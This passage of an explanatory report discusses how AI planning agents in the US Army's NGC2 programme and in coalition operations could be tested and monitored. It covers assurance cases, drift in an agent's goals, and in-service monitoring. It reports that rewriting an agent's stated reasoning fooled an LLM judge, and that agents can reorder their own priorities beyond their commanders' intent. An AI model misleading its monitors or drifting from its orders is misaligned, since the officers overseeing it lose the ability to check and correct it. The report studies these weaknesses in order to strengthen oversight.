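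GAO's report in August supports the more cautious description. Army evaluators found that a test in early 2026 integrated data with partners but did not stress the transport layer to its full capacity. They left work on broken links, data translation and system vulnerabilities to later tests. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had no detailed schedule or estimate of the full cost. Of the $3.3 billion it requested for fiscal 2026, more than half was for transport and about 4% was for the data layer. Radios cost more than software, so the split doesn't show that the Army neglected data.

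By October 2026, the programme was entering service in pieces. III Armored Corps was receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps was due to get all four, for use across thousands of miles and over interrupted links, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The Army had also hired nine companies, including the planning-software maker Onebrief, to build applications for $93.6 million over a year, Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports.

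Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, who commands I Corps, said on 13 October that the pace of the US Army's NGC2 rollout depended on resources he did not control. Congress had not yet approved the money for fiscal 2027 (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

### Coalitions

A common format cannot remove the differences between allies, because each nation keeps its own rules of engagement, classification system and chain of authority. Richard and colleagues imagine a coalition in which each country runs its own agent and a shared orchestrator combines the agents' summaries. When another country joins, it changes who exchanges information with whom, but engineers may treat it as just one more connection, and no national authority will have decided on the change. The allies may share a more consistent picture but find it harder to check the information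 in it or to tell who is answerable for what.

If the cargo aircraft's detour crosses a sector that an allied missile battery defends, the brigade's agent might ask the ally's agent whether the route is acceptable and receive the answer "no objection". This could mean that the battery's commander has agreed to hold fire, or only that the ally's agent found no conflict in its data. If the brigade mistakes the second for the first, the aircraft could be shot down. A fixed reply format could separate "received", "no known conflict" and "approved", and require an officer's name for "approved".

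The ally may also have located the missile site with a radar whose data it will not share. It could tell the brigade to avoid an area until six o'clock without giving a reason. The route calculator can treat the area as closed, but the brigade cannot estimate the risk or judge whether the warning is out of date. If a third country sees the aircraft's route bend around the area, it may guess what the ally was hiding.

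The ally may allow its data to be used to protect the supply flight but not to plan a strike. Once the site's position is on a shared picture, another unit's targeting software could retrieve it. The record of permitted uses therefore has to stay attached to the position through every translation, and the receiving systems have to enforce those limits.

Approval by two nations also takes time. If the battery's commander has to call a national headquarters, the duty officer's four minutes may run out while the aircraft circles. In the hour before launch, the two countries would have to agree on the corridor and on who may change it.

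## Can such a system be tested well enough to be fielded?

Even if every connection works, the brigade still has to decide whether the agent is reliable enough for real flights. Tests can support some narrow claims, such as "no route outside the approved corridors will reach the aircraft". According to Richard and colleagues, publicly documented methods can't yet support a broad claim such as "the agent plans resupply flights safely in wartime".

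### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose the brigade claims that, when a database holds a report that the air-defence site has moved, the agent will miss the report on fewer than one flight in 100. Testers plant such a report in 300 rehearsed flights, and the agent finds it every time. If the rehearsals are independent and resemble real flights, the brigade can be about 95% confident in the claim.

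To justify that "if", someone must show that the planted reports were as vague and scattered as real ones, and that the agent in service has the same model, instructions, tools and notes as the agent in the rehearsals. If the supplier has replaced the model since the rehearsals, the 300 results describe a different agent.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument that an agent will behave in service as it did in testing to be the weak point. A programme can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in service. They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which someone outside the test organisation usually makes and which also depends on need, cost and schedule.

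### What established tests take for granted

To find out where the argument fails, Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and extracted 240 test practices from them. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work on military testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on, which gave them eight assumptions in four groups.

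| Group | Testers assume that | But a planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test examples of each | Works out new actions as it goes |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | Chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | Can gain tools and subagents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one steady process | Builds each step on the last |
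| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Changes as its notes accumulate |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Can reorder its own goals |
| Composability | Parts behave in the assembled system as they did alone | Passes text between subagents that nobody specified |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in | May do more than one person can follow |

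Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to derive tests. Suppose the agent recommends the lake route in two rehearsals. In one it compares both reports on the missile site, and in the other it never opens the drone crew's report and picks the route by luck. A tester who scores only the final route passes both, so the tester has to judge the whole sequence of steps. With five plausible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences, far too many to test. Testers normally pick a few cases that can stand for the rest, but this is hard when the agent can take different steps in response to two similar requests.

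Stability means that a result still holds on the next run or a month later. In one of the study's scenarios, two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither has made a mistake. Both plans may be sound, so testers who check them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But a neighbouring headquarters that expects the cargo aircraft over the lake needs to know how often the agent would have sent a road convoy instead.

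An agent's priorities can also shift without a new order. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. Its output looks the same whether it is reacting to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent. A change at one level also gives new tasks to the levels below, so a misreading spreads. On the cargo flight, the agent might conclude that safety matters most because the commander has twice chosen the safer route, and start proposing later deliveries. Testers have no agreed measure to distinguish useful adaptation from this kind of drift.

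Composability concerns whether tests of the parts show anything about the whole. Three subagents planning supply, strikes and intelligence collection might each produce a sound plan but assume different unit positions and timings. The contradiction appears only when the orchestrator merges the plans. For the cargo flight, one subagent might approve the valley's weather for two o'clock while another finds the valley safe from the radar at three. Staff officers used to catch such contradictions by talking to each other, but the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

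The assumption that an agent can be supervised depends on the people supervising it. An agent that revises its plans continuously determines how much the reviewing officer has to check, so the officer has the least time per decision when operations are busiest. Even in calmer conditions, human review catches only some mistakes. Richard and colleagues don't assess how to restore this assumption. That would require experiments with people, and researchers can judge whether operators trust an agent the right amount only after measuring how well it performs.

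The study acknowledges several limits. It draws on public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems it describes. Formal documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do in practice, and the interviewees were found through personal relationships. Most importantly, the study inferred the difficulties from how agents and test methods work, without testing an agent. Many of the remedies it discusses come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The study is good evidence of what published test methods assume, but it can't show how often a real planning agent would fail.

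### Twenty steps at 99%

Planning the cargo flight might take an agent 20 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 82% of its plans (0.99²⁰) would be error-free. For 99% of plans to be error-free, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Each output of an agent becomes part of its next input, so its steps are not independent: a mistake at one changes the chance of a mistake at another. If the agent misreads the missile site's position at step three, it will ask for a photograph of the wrong hill and calculate the wrong risk for every route. But the photograph might show an empty hill and lead the agent to find its mistake. The true share of sound plans could therefore be higher or lower than 82%.

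The 99% figure may also be wrong for a working agent. Testers who measure each step separately give the agent clean inputs, but in a real run the agent works from its own earlier output. If that lowers reliability to 98% per step, the share of error-free plans falls to 67%.

The agent's memory creates the same problem between runs. If testers wipe the memory before each of the 300 rehearsals, the runs are independent, but the agent in service will have notes that the tested one lacked. If they leave the memory in place, one bad note can spoil many runs. Suppose the notes last a week, the testers simulate two flights a day, and a bad note makes the agent miss the report on every flight that week. The 300 rehearsals then amount to about 21 independent weeks. Twenty-one weeks without a miss give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of weeks are bad, compared with 1% for 300 independent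 rehearsals. Reaching 1% would take about 300 simulated weeks, or 4,200 flights. Software can run that many if somebody can write enough realistic reports.

### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims from the first three groups of assumptions. They find four kinds of evidence most promising, but add that the methods still have to mature. The examples in the table apply these kinds of evidence to the cargo flight.

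| Kind of claim | On the cargo flight | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only within a stated mission envelope | It plans supply flights in this sector, from these databases | Rehearsals spread across the stated conditions | An enemy can create conditions that nobody listed |
| The steps are sound as well as the answer | It reads both reports before comparing routes | Rules checked against the log of each run | Some steps have no agreed right answer |
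| Software enforces the critical limits | No route outside the corridors reaches the aircraft | Tests or a formal proof of the upload tool | A permitted route can still be a bad one |
| Variation between runs is known | The same inputs give the same route in 95% of runs | Many runs from an identical starting point | The figure holds only for that starting point |

Manufacturers of automated cars state the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle, then test across that range. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy, unlike other drivers, will try to make the system fail.

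Testers can write rules about the order of events, such as "the agent must open every report on the site before it calls the route calculator". An ordinary program can check such a rule however the agent words its text. Testers can also ask another language model to judge the logs, but that judge can be fooled. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend such judges more for exploring and sorting results than for certification.

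The third is the easiest to support for the brigade because the upload tool's geometric check does not depend on the model or the agent's memory.

Each time the supplier changes the model, testers need enough rehearsals to tell a real drop in performance from chance. Suppose the current model produces a sound plan in 90 of 100 rehearsals and its replacement in 85. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally good models more than a quarter of the time. The testers would need about 700 rehearsals of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of five percentage points. Published research has the same problem. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

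The other six claims are harder to test. Two concern tracing a change in behaviour to its cause and getting a correction to every part of the system in time. The other four concern groups of agents, including whether testers can trace an error to the subagent that made it. Testers can look for a cause by changing one item in the agent's memory and nothing else. If deleting the note about the commander's preference brings back the earlier delivery times, the note explains the shift. This works only if the system recorded where each note came from.

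### Evidence with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about an agent can come only from using it, so the decision to field it has to be renewed throughout its service. They borrow several methods from industries that certify changing systems, such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

Monitoring would compare the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it calls and in what order, with a baseline from testing. If the software keeps updating the baseline, it can miss a slow decline, so the brigade also needs a fixed reference. One option is to keep a copy of the agent exactly as the testers approved it and give both versions a sample of real requests. When their plans differ, the agent's notes have probably changed its behaviour, but an officer still has to judge whether the change is for the better.

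Test results would also expire on a set date or when something relevant changes, much as a security approval covers only one configuration. Adding a subagent would require reviewing the case for the whole system again, since agents that are safe separately may not be safe together. A named person would be responsible for each question the tests leave open. The brigade's list might look like this.

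| What stays unknown | Who owns it | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent finds reports in an unfamiliar format | Intelligence officer | When a reporting unit changes its format |
| How far its notes have changed its searches | Officer responsible for the agent | Every week, after comparison with the approved copy |
| Whether a new model plans as well as the old one | The same officer | On the day of the update |
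| Whether the enemy has learned which routes it prefers | Commander | After any loss or near miss |

Ownership makes somebody responsible for noticing when an old test result no longer applies, and for stopping the agent if nobody has replaced that result, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

Staged fielding limits the harm in the meantime. For a month, the agent could plan each flight alongside the staff without anyone using its routes. The staff could then use its comparisons, later fly its routes after approving them, and finally let it send detours inside the corridors. The agent would move back a stage when the evidence supporting its current stage expired. The first stage tests the agent on real reports at little risk, but it can't show how officers behave once they rely on the agent.

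Army Cyber Command has done something similar in network operations, giving its agents more freedom step by step. MeriTalk reports that the command's task force began in April with agents for a few roles, such as data engineers, and has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents.

All of this requires people to do the checking, and some officials in GAO's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects could not count on having them. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ.

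### What the official guidance covers

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which shows whether forces can use a system effectively in realistic conditions. It already requires much of what Richard and colleagues recommend. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Programmes need a plan for monitoring the system in service and criteria for retesting it. Test organisations must also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance gets worse.

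However, the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. The manual could therefore cover the classifier that labels the drone crew's photograph, but not the language model that decides whether to look at it.

In 2025 the Pentagon also published guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. One is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and another covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). In the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for this work describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging." GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies for weapon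 systems by the end of the year. GAO had recommended frequent testing throughout development, using digital replicas of the system.

Britain and NATO provide definitions and measures that apply to agents, but testers would still need methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's January 2026 document on test and evaluation, which Richard and colleagues cite, describes test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence to understand and improve systems and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. The study uses measures of effectiveness from NATO's code of best practice for assessing command and control to describe what goes wrong in a headquarters when test results are misleading. It doesn't give separate results for each country, so it can't show whether British testers are ahead of American ones.

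The Pentagon has been slow to carry out its responsible-AI plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period.

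### The case for fielding early

The Department of War's January strategy, which puts the risks of delay above those of imperfect AI, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy calls for commanders to experiment continuously in the field, get feedback within days and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt.

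There is a serious argument for fielding such a system before the test evidence is complete. No rehearsal fully reproduces a war, and Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence can be gathered only in service. Waiting also does harm, since a staff that needs an extra hour to find a route leaves wounded soldiers without blood. Enemies won't wait either, as Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued about cyber defence in October, MeriTalk reports. Commanders have already used such software in combat. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US operations against Iran put AI at the heart of American warfighting.

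But forces learn from use only if they record what happened and can tell whether a plan succeeded because it was good or because they were lucky. The strategy calls for measuring how fast commands deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions. Only the effect on missions could reveal a bad plan, because use also grows when people approve the agent's plans out of habit.

Rare faults are a bigger difficulty. At two flights a day, a fault that occurs once in 500 flights would take about eight months to appear, on average, and the supplier might have replaced the model several times by then. The brigade can't rely on the suppliers' tests alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026, as Richard and colleagues note.

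The brigade should therefore decide how early to field the agent by how much harm a mistake would do. The staff can discard a bad draft, so the brigade could let the agent draft route comparisons almost at once, provided that the staff also check the original reports. It has much less reason to let a new agent send detours, since a mistake could lose the aircraft and the blood. If the board waives a test, the brigade should add the missing result to its list of unknowns, with an owner and a deadline for running the test.
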